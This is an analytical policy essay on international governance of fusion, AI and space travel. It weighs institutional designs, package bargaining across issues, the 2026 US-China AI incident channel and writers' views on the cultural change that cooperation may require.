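The United States once had a stronger body of this kind. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, with a board split equally between the two parties, and committees asked it to study subjects they expected to legislate on. It produced about 750 studies, including one on AI and computing research in 1985, one on international fusion research in 1987 and one on orbital debris in 1990, so a single expert office could evidently handle all three subjects. The office cost roughly $20 million a year, and Congress closed it in 1995 to save money. An international office would depend even more on the goodwill of governments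 that might dislike its findings.

The ETC Group, a small campaigning organisation that began in Canada, has argued since the early 2000s for something closer to a regulator, an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies. Under this treaty, governments would follow important inventions from an early stage and, with the public taking part, examine their social and environmental effects before they came into wide use. The convention would cover any powerful technology, so nobody would first have to show that fusion, AI and space travel belong together.

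The difficulty is timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when it is new and nobody knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on it. Fusion is still at the early stage, so a convention could examine its neutron problem before anyone sells a plant. Companies and customers are starting to depend on satellite constellations and already depend on AI, which has more than a billion users. A permanent body could reassess each technology as evidence arrived, but it would need the power to make companies withdraw products, which governments would be much slower to grant.

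Nobody has negotiated the ETC Group's convention. The closest precedent concerns geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. In 2010, after the ETC Group and others had campaigned for it, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention asked governments to hold off until there was an adequate scientific basis for such projects. They made exceptions for small experiments, and the decision isn't binding. Geoengineering also had few paying customers, so waiting meant losing little revenue. Under a similar request about AI, companies would have to give up billions of dollars a month.

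### Planetary subsidiarity

In their 2024 book *Children of a Modest Star*, Blake and Gilman propose a rule for deciding who should govern what. They begin with COVID-19, which spread across borders while national governments kept most of the authority to fight it. Their rule extends subsidiarity, an old principle in Catholic social thought and EU law, to the planet. As the magazine Noema explains it, whatever one level can't handle moves up to the next, and a higher level must not take over what a lower one can do. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Do We Need Planetary Institutions to Solve Problems?* (2024), they would move considerable authority away from national governments, both up to planetary institutions and down to local ones.

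The examples in *Children of a Modest Star* are climate change and pandemics, each with a separate planetary institution. Its authors, quoted in One Earth's *Children of a Modest Star and the search for governance*, say the book is "not a white paper or a policy report". They don't work out what the rule would mean for fusion, AI or space travel, but it can be applied to one decision in each.

| Level | Fusion reactor licence | Satellite constellation | Frontier AI training run |
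|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Site, water and emergency plans | Launch noise and ground stations | Land, water and power for the data centre |
| National | Radiation safety and approval of the design | The company's licence and insurance | Privacy, liability and protection against theft |
| Planetary | Inspection for bomb material | Radio frequencies and the total number of satellites | Minimum safety tests, and checks that no country skips them |

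Fusion would need very little new governance. County and national regulators could continue to handle most reactor licensing, because an accident would chiefly affect people nearby. Under the rule, only countries without nuclear experts would have reactor designs approved at a higher level, perhaps by the licensing organisation that Kaiser and colleagues propose. Only the risk of bomb material clearly needs a global body, and the IAEA could take that on if its members widened its remit.

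The rule gives a different result for the satellite constellation. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already coordinates radio frequencies. To stop companies reserving frequencies they never use, it also requires the owner of a large constellation to launch 10 percent of its satellites within two years of a set date, half within five and all within seven. But it doesn't decide how many satellites an orbit can safely hold. The American FCC in effect decided that for everyone when it approved SpaceX's million satellites. Under the rule, a planetary body would limit the number of satellites at each altitude, and national regulators would license companies within that limit. Governments would then have to agree how to share out the places, which would probably be harder than setting the limits.

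AI training runs are the hardest case. A national agency may be able to test a model, but everyone's safety still depends on the most careless country. The sensible division would have a global body set the minimum tests, check that national agencies carry them out, and do the testing itself where no agency exists. It would also have to decide which runs the rules cover. Because training a model of a given ability takes fewer and fewer operations, a fixed limit such as MacAskill's 10^27 operations would soon miss dangerous models, while lowering the limit over time would send more and more decisions to the global body.

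The three technologies can therefore share this rule without sharing an agency. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to decide when a lower level has failed. The EU has tried to solve this by letting national parliaments object. If parliaments holding a third of the votes complain within eight weeks that a proposed law belongs at national level, the European Commission must reconsider it. They reached that threshold three times in the system's first decade, and the Commission withdrew one proposal and kept two. The EU's court has never struck down a law for breaching subsidiarity. The principle influences debate but has done little to stop a higher authority that thinks it should act.

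City Journal, an American conservative magazine, objects that Blake and Gilman would entrust the world's largest problems to elite institutions, when distrust of elites is already one of those problems. Their plan partly answers this by giving towns more powers too. But residents could lobby a council about a data centre's water use and still have no way to remove the people who decided whether its AI was safe.

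Planetary thinking doesn't always lead to planetary institutions either. Shoshitaishvili and Sideris argue in *The New Planetary Nationalism* that governments and technology companies increasingly think on the scale of the planet in order to dominate it. They cite the US Space Force, which aims for "space superiority", and the treatment of AI as a race with China. Nationalist politicians free the companies from regulation, the companies give the politicians impressive technology, and neither group has much reason to build the institutions that Blake and Gilman want.

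### Overlapping bodies with nobody in charge

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect overlapping institutions to form because AI raises too many different problems, and the great powers distrust each other too much, for any single body to govern it. Together, these institutions should build scientific understanding, set standards, share AI's benefits and protect collective security. The paper covers only AI, but its reasoning applies with more force when fusion and space travel are included.

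Climate change already has a regime complex. It includes UN treaties, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks, clubs of large economies and a network of cities, and none of them can give orders to the rest. One advantage is that countries can try different routes, including some that would not exist under a single climate body. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, gases that barely affect ozone but strongly warm the planet. They already had the right experts, a fund for poorer countries and a habit of meeting their targets, so they could act faster than the main climate conference.

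A regime complex is also resilient. When the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, the ozone treaty, the city network and other countries' climate laws carried on. If a single authority oversaw fusion, AI and space travel, losing its strongest member could cripple governance of all three. Klein and Patrick add that different bodies can have different members. A small expert group can move quickly on one problem while the UN involves every country in another, and governments can begin with voluntary rules long before they could agree on a treaty.

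The same freedom lets governments choose the most favorable forum, as the United States did in 2026 when it rejected AI controls at the UN but promoted light rules in the G20. Governments that endorsed both the G20 guidelines and the call for an AI institution can cite whichever suits them. Klein and Patrick cite computer security as a warning, because from 2019 to 2021 the UN ran two parallel negotiations on it with much the same agenda, one promoted by the United States and the other by Russia.

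Forum shopping may get worse as power spreads. According to UA.News' *UN calls for Security Council reform over veto paralysis*, the UN's World Social Report 2026 counts 34 countries with significant influence over others, up from six in the 1970s. The report warns that rivalry could encourage small coalitions at the expense of wider bodies. Klein and Patrick propose agreeing on shared principles early and including rivals where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to its AI summit in 2023. That would help, but the principles have to be more specific than the ones governments have signed so far, because a promise of "responsible" AI is vague enough to suit almost any forum.

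Separate bodies also leave gaps, and for these three technologies the gaps matter more than the overlaps. Climate bodies interfere with one another, whereas the work of the IAEA, the UN space committee and the AI Dialogue barely overlaps. Adding more separate bodies won't by itself fill the gaps around fusion engines and orbital data centres.

### A desk for cases that fall between

A common roof could therefore start with the narrow job of deciding who handles a case that no existing body clearly covers. The IAEA, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's offices for space and AI could run a small joint secretariat. Any government could bring it a case, such as a satellite that trains AI models. Within a few months, the secretariat would either name a lead agency or announce that none had the authority to act. If none did, governments would at least know exactly what was missing.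 The secretariat would need no inspectors or new treaty.

Food safety shows how separate agencies can produce common rules with real consequences without a new regulator. The UN's food and health agencies both had a claim on the subject, and in the early 1960s they set up a joint commission, the Codex Alimentarius, to write standards. The standards are voluntary, but since 1995, under World Trade Organization rules, a country's food law has been presumed acceptable if it follows them. Governments that depart from Codex therefore risk losing a trade dispute.

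The Codex commission hasn't removed disagreement. In 2012 it approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67, and the EU and China kept their bans. Governments would fight at least as hard over AI tests, and American companies might not care about a trade penalty if their most valuable customers were at home. Still, a joint standard for data centre satellites, covering both debris and access to their records, would give importing countries something specific to demand. SpaceX must have its first such satellite working by 2033, which leaves about as much time as Codex took to settle the ractopamine limits.

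## Would bargaining over all three at once make agreement easier?

Bargaining over fusion, AI and space travel together could make agreement easier if each country would lose from a deal on one technology but gain more from a deal on another. Governments could then accept the losses in return for the gains, an approach called issue linkage. But a package can fail in more ways than a single agreement, and no government has yet tried to trade concessions across these three technologies.

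### How a package can help

Suppose countries A and B are considering two agreements. Under the first, B would accept limits on its AI that make A safer. Under the second, A would share its fusion technology with B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreement alone | +5 | −2 |
| Fusion agreement alone | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

B refuses the AI agreement and A refuses the fusion agreement, even though each agreement would produce a combined gain of 3. If they sign both, each country gains 3. A could instead pay B to accept the AI limits, but voters rarely like sending money to a rival, and governments often find it easier to offer concessions.

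In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, the economists Tollison and Willett (1979) noticed that in most well-known linkages, a country that was strong in one area was trying to use its strength to win in another. President Nixon, for example, got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. Tollison and Willett argued that linkage could also benefit both sides, since governments can exchange concessions much as traders exchange goods.

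In 1980 the political scientist Ernst Haas described three ways of linking issues in negotiations. A tactical linkage joins unrelated issues to gain bargaining power. A fragmented linkage keeps a coalition together when its members share a broad goal but are unsure how the issues affect one another. A substantive linkage rests on shared knowledge that the issues are connected, and Haas thought this the best basis for lasting cooperation. AI and space are substantively linked wherever companies put data centres in orbit. Fusion would mostly be a tactical addition, offered to countries that dislike the rest of the agreement.

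James Sebenius, who had worked on the American side in the Law of the Sea talks, showed in 1983 that adding an issue can also destroy an agreement. Suppose A and B add a deal on lunar mining in which A loses 4 and B gains 1. A's total falls from +3 to −1, so it rejects the whole package, although the two countries together would still gain 3. They could keep the other two agreements by dropping the lunar mining deal.

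### Why a package can fail

Some agreements can be reached without a package deal. If talks on AI, fusion and space each have an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Governments that insist on all or nothing would end up with no agreement almost half the time. If they negotiated separately, they would fail on all three issues less than 1 percent of the time and settle 2.4 of them on average.

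The outcomes of real talks are not independent, since good relations would help all three and a war would probably end all three. The package's chance of success would therefore lie somewhere between 51 and 80 percent, which is still worse than separate talks. Linking the talks is worth the risk mainly for agreements that would fail alone, like both of those in the first example.

Larger talks are also slower and more expensive. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that early writers on linkage stressed the added time and expense as well as the benefits. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, modelled a formal rule that any agreement must cover several issues. The rule sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference, and sometimes destabilised an agreement that would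 otherwise have lasted.

Each side also has to believe that the other will deliver. In the first example, suppose B limits its AI this year and A promises to share its fusion technology later. If A breaks its promise, A gains 5 instead of 3, and B loses 2. B should accept only if it thinks A is more than 40 percent likely to deliver, because 40 percent of B's gain of 5 equals its loss of 2. Fusion makes agreement harder because its benefits come so late. If B's gain arrives in 20 years and B discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the gain is worth only about 1.9 today, less than the 2 B gives up, so B should refuse even if it trusts A completely.

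Countries often exchange concessions in small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other stops. This would work fairly well for launches or reactor parts, but less well for AI, because a country that built a superintelligence halfway through might not need the rest of the bargain.

Packages also attract spoilers, groups that can wreck an agreement they dislike. A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes in the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. Suppose 15 senators oppose limits on AI, 12 oppose sharing fusion technology and 10 oppose rules on space mining. No group could block a separate treaty alone, but if the groups don't overlap, their 37 votes would defeat the package. Linkage is meant to persuade some of these senators to accept the part they dislike to get a part they want. That is less likely if AI laboratories, fusion companies and SpaceX all lobby against the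 package.

### Linkage as a threat

Governments can also use linkage to enforce an agreement, by threatening to withhold something valuable from countries that break it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that failed to satisfy an international AI inspectorate. The plan builds on existing American export controls, which already depend on help from other chipmaking countries.

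Chips suit this purpose because a cheating country would lose the equipment it needs to keep cheating. Exclusion from fusion research would do little harm for years, and exclusion from American rockets would have little effect on China, which has its own. But the threat of withholding chips weakens as countries learn to make their own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips the United States would license for sale to them, because China was building its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

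The best precedent for linking issues is the Montreal Protocol, which banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. A country that refused to join lost suppliers and customers, and every country eventually joined. The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, is a warning. The Soviet Union, which also objected to a limit on American loans, cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975. The number of Jews it allowed to leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975.

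Threats that link issues can also spread a dispute from one to another. If the penalty for hiding a fusion experiment were the loss of AI cooperation, a small violation in one field could end cooperation in both. This may be one reason why most agreements keep issues apart, which economists call ringfencing. In a student paper hosted by the University of Nottingham, Vaaßen finds that linkage becomes less likely when one shock affects several issues at once. That is a serious problem for these three technologies, because a crisis over Taiwan, for instance, would strain cooperation on all three.

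### The Law of the Sea package

The largest test of a package deal is the UN conference that wrote the Convention on the Law of the Sea between 1973 and 1982. Coastal countries wanted the fish and oil near their shores. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted their navies to pass freely through narrow straits. Poorer countries wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed. Governments agreed to treat all of this as one package, and the treaty barred countries from opting out of individual parts, with a few stated exceptions.

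Negotiating the issues as a package produced bargains that separate talks might not have. Coastal countries got economic rights out to 200 nautical miles, and naval powers got a right of passage through straits that would otherwise have fallen under national control. In April 1982, 130 countries voted for the convention and 4 against, with 17 abstentions.

The United States, one of the four, objected to the rules on seabed mining. The following year, President Reagan announced that the country would follow the treaty's navigation rules as existing custom, and he claimed a 200-mile zone for it. The United States thus got most of what it wanted from the package without accepting the mining rules. The convention took effect only in November 1994, after governments had rewritten those rules to satisfy the rich countries. Linkage helped to settle fishing and navigation, but it let a dispute over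 an industry that did not yet exist delay the rest of the treaty for 12 years.

Space mining could likewise hold up a package that includes AI. MacAskill's suggested agenda for his convention includes dividing up the resources of space, which governments may need to settle eventually but less urgently than limits on AI. A government that cared most about owning lunar ice could block safety rules that it would otherwise accept. The navigation rules also show that a country can sometimes benefit from a treaty without joining. This would be easy with AI safety, since a country outside the agreement would be safer if the countries inside it were more careful.

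Bundling issues together has had mixed results in trade talks. The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, required governments to accept the whole package or none of it. Poorer countries agreed to stricter patent rules partly in return for better access to rich countries' markets for clothing and farm goods. The Doha Round began in 2001 under the same rule and never finished. In 2013 governments took out one of its easier parts, an agreement to simplify customs procedures, and adopted it separately.

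### American technology deals with allies

In 2025 the United States signed separate Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. The Japanese deal comes closest to covering the whole subject, because it names AI, fusion and space, along with quantum computing, biotechnology and telecommunications. The British deal concentrates on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, including fusion. The South Korean deal covers AI and space but has no section on fusion.

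These deals show that diplomats can cover all three technologies in one document, but they are weak evidence for the theory of issue linkage. They are non-binding promises of joint research, investment and friendly regulation. Nobody gives up anything on fusion to gain something on space, and the texts place no limits on dangerous AI. The allies have similar aims and nearly every item benefits both sides, so they don't need to offset losses.

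The British deal was linked to trade. Under its terms, it takes effect alongside progress on a wider economic agreement. In December 2025 the United States suspended it, reportedly to win concessions on matters such as British food standards and a tax on technology companies. Research on fusion and AI thus became leverage in a trade dispute. Tollison and Willett thought this was the most common use of linkage.

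### The United States and China in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. But in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

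Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, puts tariffs fifth, AI seventh and the lease of two giant pandas to an Atlanta zoo eighth. The two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel to discuss AI incidents. The American list adds Chinese purchases of coal, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*.

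| Subject | What they agreed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A dialogue and an incident channel | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Tariffs | Better terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a two-month extension of the trade truce | Final terms of the tariff cuts |
| Coal | China to buy at least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 | Absent from China's list |
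| Rare earths | To keep working on American shortages | When shipments would recover |
| Military crises | To sign a memorandum on communication "as soon as possible" | The text |

The AI channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI agent from one country attacked a bank in the other, each government could use the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate before responding. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said how serious an incident had to be to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's list called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

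Neither the United States nor China agreed to limit its AI. Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said he was "not looking to open it up" to China because America was at least a year ahead. His administration had just rejected global controls on AI at the UN, so it was evidently willing to talk to its main rival as long as the talks didn't slow American AI development.

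On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies.

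Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. Bessent described a more specific understanding, that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that they have not explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. In the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi says only that AI should always remain under human control.

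Bessent's wording also left unclear which decisions he meant. He spoke first of "any military decisions that SI makes" and then of a "major military operation". A drone choosing its own target would fall under the first phrase but probably not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A person with ten seconds to approve a strike takes part in the decision but has little control over it.

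Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that promise in writing. The 2026 understanding covers much more, but for now it rests mostly on one official's account. It would be valuable if the two militaries turned it into orders.

### Did they trade AI for anything?

There is little sign that the AI channel was traded for tariff cuts or coal purchases. Neither public account makes it conditional on either. The tariff cuts balance each other, since they cover $30 billion of goods on each side. The coal purchases favour the United States, but neither government connected them to AI. Both countries also give up very little by accepting an incident channel, so neither needed compensation. Private promises are possible, though the evidence from November suggests otherwise. The chip controls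 angered China, yet the understanding on military AI went ahead, and Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

The summits may still have helped indirectly, because leaders want results to announce, and that gives officials a reason to finish work that might otherwise drag on. Bessent, who led much of the trade diplomacy, also worked on the AI channel before the September summit. Having one official work on both subjects falls short of issue linkage, which requires a government to give way on one matter in return for a gain on another.

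Trump and Xi made a bargain of that kind a year earlier, in South Korea. China promised to lift its export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip companies, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States kept its higher tariffs suspended and delayed an export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms, as Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* describes. Both have a reason to keep the bargain because each had found a way to hurt the other, but the bargain does nothing to make AI safer.

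A trade over AI safety would probably involve chips. China could accept inspections of its largest data centres in return for better chips, and the United States could accept similar inspections for a steady supply of rare earths. But better chips would help China catch up, which is why Trump says he would be content not to sell it any. Fusion and space would add less to the bargain. The United States leads in AI and rockets, so it would expect compensation for accepting limits on either. Of the three technologies, China has the most to offer in fusion, where it files most of the leading patents, but nobody can yet sell fusion power.

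The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. The AI channel should not depend on what they decide about tariffs, because governments will need it most when relations are worst. China suspended several military talks with the United States in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

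## What cultural and political changes do writers say cooperation requires?

Governments can stop cooperating when relations worsen, as China has done with its military and nuclear talks. Some writers therefore think lasting cooperation over powerful technologies requires deeper cultural or political change. Carl Sagan, Frank White and Michio Kaku write about people coming to feel part of one planet. Toby Ord and Nayef Al-Rodhan want governments to accept new duties to future generations and for one another's security. Jonathan Blake, Nils Gilman and David Wood want to change who holds power and who can check it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty during the Cold War, which suggests that countries can cooperate before their people feel like one community. None of these writers plans for fusion, AI and space travel together, and only Kaku gives fusion much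 of a role.

### Technological adolescence

Sagan, the American astronomer who presented the television series *Cosmos*, thought that a civilisation enters a "technological adolescence" when it gains the power to destroy itself before it has learned restraint. In the 1980 book of the series, he used this idea to estimate how many civilisations exist in the galaxy. He guessed that technical civilisations had arisen on about a billion planets. If each survived for a hundred-millionth of its planet's lifetime, a matter of decades, about ten would exist today. If 1 percent of them got through adolescence and lasted as long as their planets, there would be about ten million.

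As a remedy, he wanted people to extend their loyalty to the species and the planet, as they had earlier extended it from family and band to tribes, cities and nations. In a commentary for the series' tenth anniversary, which *Our Technological Adolescence* reproduces, he took the fall of the "mighty walls" between ideologies as a sign that some of his hopes were coming true.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The essay begins with the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. Amodei thinks humanity now faces that question. Adolescence is a hopeful comparison, because most teenagers grow up and have adults to copy. Humanity knows of no older civilisation, though Dreier (2022), writing for the Planetary Society,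 which Sagan co-founded, describes Sagan's hope that one might exist and want to help.

Sagan was right that a civilisation able to destroy itself needs restraint. Fear can produce that restraint too, so a wider loyalty may be helpful but not necessary.

### The overview effect

White, an American writer, named the overview effect in a 1987 book based on interviews with astronauts and their writings. Many of them reported that seeing the Earth whole, with its thin atmosphere and no visible borders, made them feel protective of it and less attached to national quarrels. Edgar Mitchell, who walked on the Moon in 1971, called the feeling an "instant global consciousness". White expected the change to spread through society as more people travelled into space or came to see the planet as astronauts do, so that space travel would help to create the outlook needed to govern it.

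The dates don't fit the idea that this outlook has to come before cooperation. Governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, almost two years before the crew of Apollo 8 became the first people to see the whole planet at once, on a flight made during a race to the Moon between two rival governments. Nielsen, who writes about the future of civilisations on the website Centauri Dreams, traces a path from that race to the 1975 docking of an American and a Soviet spacecraft, and then to the International Space Station. On this account, the programmes produced the friendlier outlook.

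Seeing Earth from orbit also does not reliably change people's loyalties. In July 2022, after more than three months on the International Space Station, three Russian cosmonauts posed there with the flags of Russian-backed territories in eastern Ukraine.

### Kaku's planetary civilisation

The physicist Michio Kaku expects unity to come with growth. He relies on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. In Kaku's version, a Type I civilisation commands all the energy that reaches its planet from its star, a Type II civilisation the whole output of the star, and a Type III civilisation that of a galaxy. Sagan added a formula for the steps in between:

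K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, whose logarithm is 13.3, so K is about 0.73. Type I begins at 10¹⁶ watts on Sagan's formula, 500 times what humanity uses.

In *Physics of the Future* (2011), Kaku suggests that humanity could reach Type I in about 100 years, with fusion among the likely sources of power. Energy use would have to grow 6.4 percent a year. At 2 percent, closer to the recent pace, it would take more than 300 years. He sees world trade, the internet and shared entertainment as the beginnings of a planetary culture, and explains terrorism as a violent reaction against it. His theory is hard to test because he counts both the merging of cultures and the resistance to it as evidence.

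The link between energy use and political unity is also weak. Kardashev set Type I at about 4 × 10¹² watts, roughly what the world used in 1964. By that definition, humanity had already reached Type I two years after the Cuban missile crisis. Two hostile blocs could use 10¹⁶ watts as easily as a world federation could.

Countries may have to cooperate before they can use fusion on a very large scale. If fusion plants on Earth produced 10¹⁶ watts, their waste heat would equal about 8 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs and would warm it by roughly five degrees Celsius, not counting knock-on effects. Countries would have to agree on a limit or move much of their industry into space.

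### Treaties between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements without anything like a shared identity.

| Agreement | Relations at the time | What both governments wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Nuclear arms race | No rival military bases there |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | War in Vietnam | No rival claim to the Moon |
| Smallpox eradication, 1967 to 1980 | Rivalry, a thaw, then the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | An end to the disease and to the cost of vaccination |
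| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Gorbachev's reforms under way | Fewer missiles in Europe |

The Outer Space Treaty calls astronauts "envoys of mankind", but the United States and the Soviet Union didn't have to believe in a common mankind to sign it. At the time, the United States had nearly 400,000 troops in Vietnam and the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam. Neither knew who would reach the Moon first, so a ban on claiming it protected both. Bombs in orbit would have been harder to aim and control than missiles on the ground, and each country could track the other's launches.

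The Outer Space Treaty is good evidence that cooperation doesn't require a shared identity, though it was an easy case because it banned things that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union badly wanted to do. Limits on AI would require much more. The 1987 INF Treaty is a closer comparison, since it made the two countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles and admit each other's inspectors to their bases.

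Ideas may have mattered in 1987. Shoshitaishvili and Sideris note that Gorbachev credited the geoscientist Vladimir Vernadsky with helping to inspire his "new thinking". Vernadsky had written of a noosphere, a planet-wide layer of human thought and activity. Gorbachev also had a struggling economy and good reason to spend less on weapons, so nobody can say how much the idea contributed. Even if it was decisive, only a leader and his advisers had to change their thinking, without the Soviet public first adopting a planetary identity.

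### Concern for future generations

Ord also thinks of humanity as an adolescent. He reasons in *The Precipice* that a typical species lasts about a million years and humans have existed for about 200,000, which would make humanity 16 in a life of 80. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at about 1 in 6 over the next century. If the risk stayed that high, the chance of getting through ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 percent. So he wants existential security, where the risk is low and stays low. He thinks this requires people to see themselves as partners with the generations before and after them.

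His argument rests partly on economics. The United States has about one-twentieth of the world's people, so it gets about one-twentieth of the benefit when it prevents a worldwide disaster. A government that cares only about its own citizens will therefore spend too little. Suppose some protection costs $100 billion and is worth $100 to each person alive. Americans would gain about $34 billion, so the United States would not buy it alone. The whole world would gain about $820 billion, so countries could share the cost and all come out ahead, even if they didn't care about one another.

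People born in 2100 can't pay a share or sign a treaty, however, and their interests count only if living people choose to count them. Only some kinds of cooperation require this concern for the future. Testing AI systems protects people alive now, so self-interest could be enough. Leaving room in orbit, or a fair share of the solar system's resources, for people not yet born would require the new norm of concern for the future.

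Ord also proposes that once humanity is safe, it should hold a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. He suggested that it might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years. Robin Hanson rejects the idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a milder objection, arguing that the long reflection and MacAskill's similar idea of "viatopia" sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice, and it recommends adapting existing liberal institutions instead. This objection is strong in the case of space, because somebody would have to stop every group that wanted to leave early, possibly for thousands of years. But people can care about future generations without accepting a long reflection,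 as they do when they save for their grandchildren.

### Security for everyone

Al-Rodhan wants rules for AI and space to be "multi-sum rather than zero-sum". In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other's loss. Under his multi-sum principle, set out in a 2007 book, no state can be secure unless individuals, the environment, other states and other cultures are secure too. He wants governments to build this principle into the rules before a crisis.

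Suppose a shared system for tracking satellites were worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China. Both would gain, so a government that thinks as Al-Rodhan recommends would join. But China might refuse for fear that the United States would turn its extra 2 into military strength. That fear would be reasonable if the two countries might fight. Inspections and limits on weapons might remove it, but telling China to think differently would not. Multi-sum thinking therefore looks more like a result of successful agreements than a condition for the first one. It should come most easily in fusion, where a country can't quickly turn a cheaper power station into a weapon, and least easily in AI.

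### Sharing out sovereignty

Blake and Gilman argue that governments have already passed much of the work of governing to UN agencies, the EU, cities and companies, but have kept sovereignty, the right to the final say over what happens in their territory. They illustrate the drawback with two climate agreements. The Kyoto Protocol had stronger binding rules, but major emitters stayed out, while the Paris Agreement brought in nearly every country by letting each choose its own target.

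In the introduction to their book, Blake and Gilman criticise the "fetishization of national sovereignty" and note that the sovereign nation state became the worldwide standard only in the 1960s. They propose planetary bodies, each limited to one problem, that would put experts at the centre of decisions and answer to "new forms of democratic publics" rather than to governments. They admit that this is unlikely soon. Their list of planetary problems includes space junk and, with a "maybe", AI, but not fusion.

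Other agreements suggest that states can achieve a lot without giving up the final say. In a review of the book, Simon Dalby credits the ozone treaty's success to its flexibility and its support for research (Sluga, Dalby and colleagues, 2025, *Roundtable XXVI-24*). International judges have long treated treaties as a use of sovereignty. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the right to make binding agreements is an attribute of a sovereign state. By that reasoning, a country that admitted AI inspectors would be exercising its sovereignty.

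A harder question is whether a country can take back the authority it has shared. Britain could leave the EU because the treaties allowed it to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave after three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty with the same clause could fail just when a member was ready to build a superintelligence. A long notice period, like the ten years for which ITER's members had to stay, would make countries share sovereignty meaningfully while still letting them leave. AI governance probably needs no more of Blake and Gilman's idea than that.

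Dalby also notes that the book contains little about national security. He finds this partly useful, because he thinks the trouble often comes from treating planetary problems as contests between rival territories. But it leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to apply the book to AI or rockets, which governments guard for security reasons.

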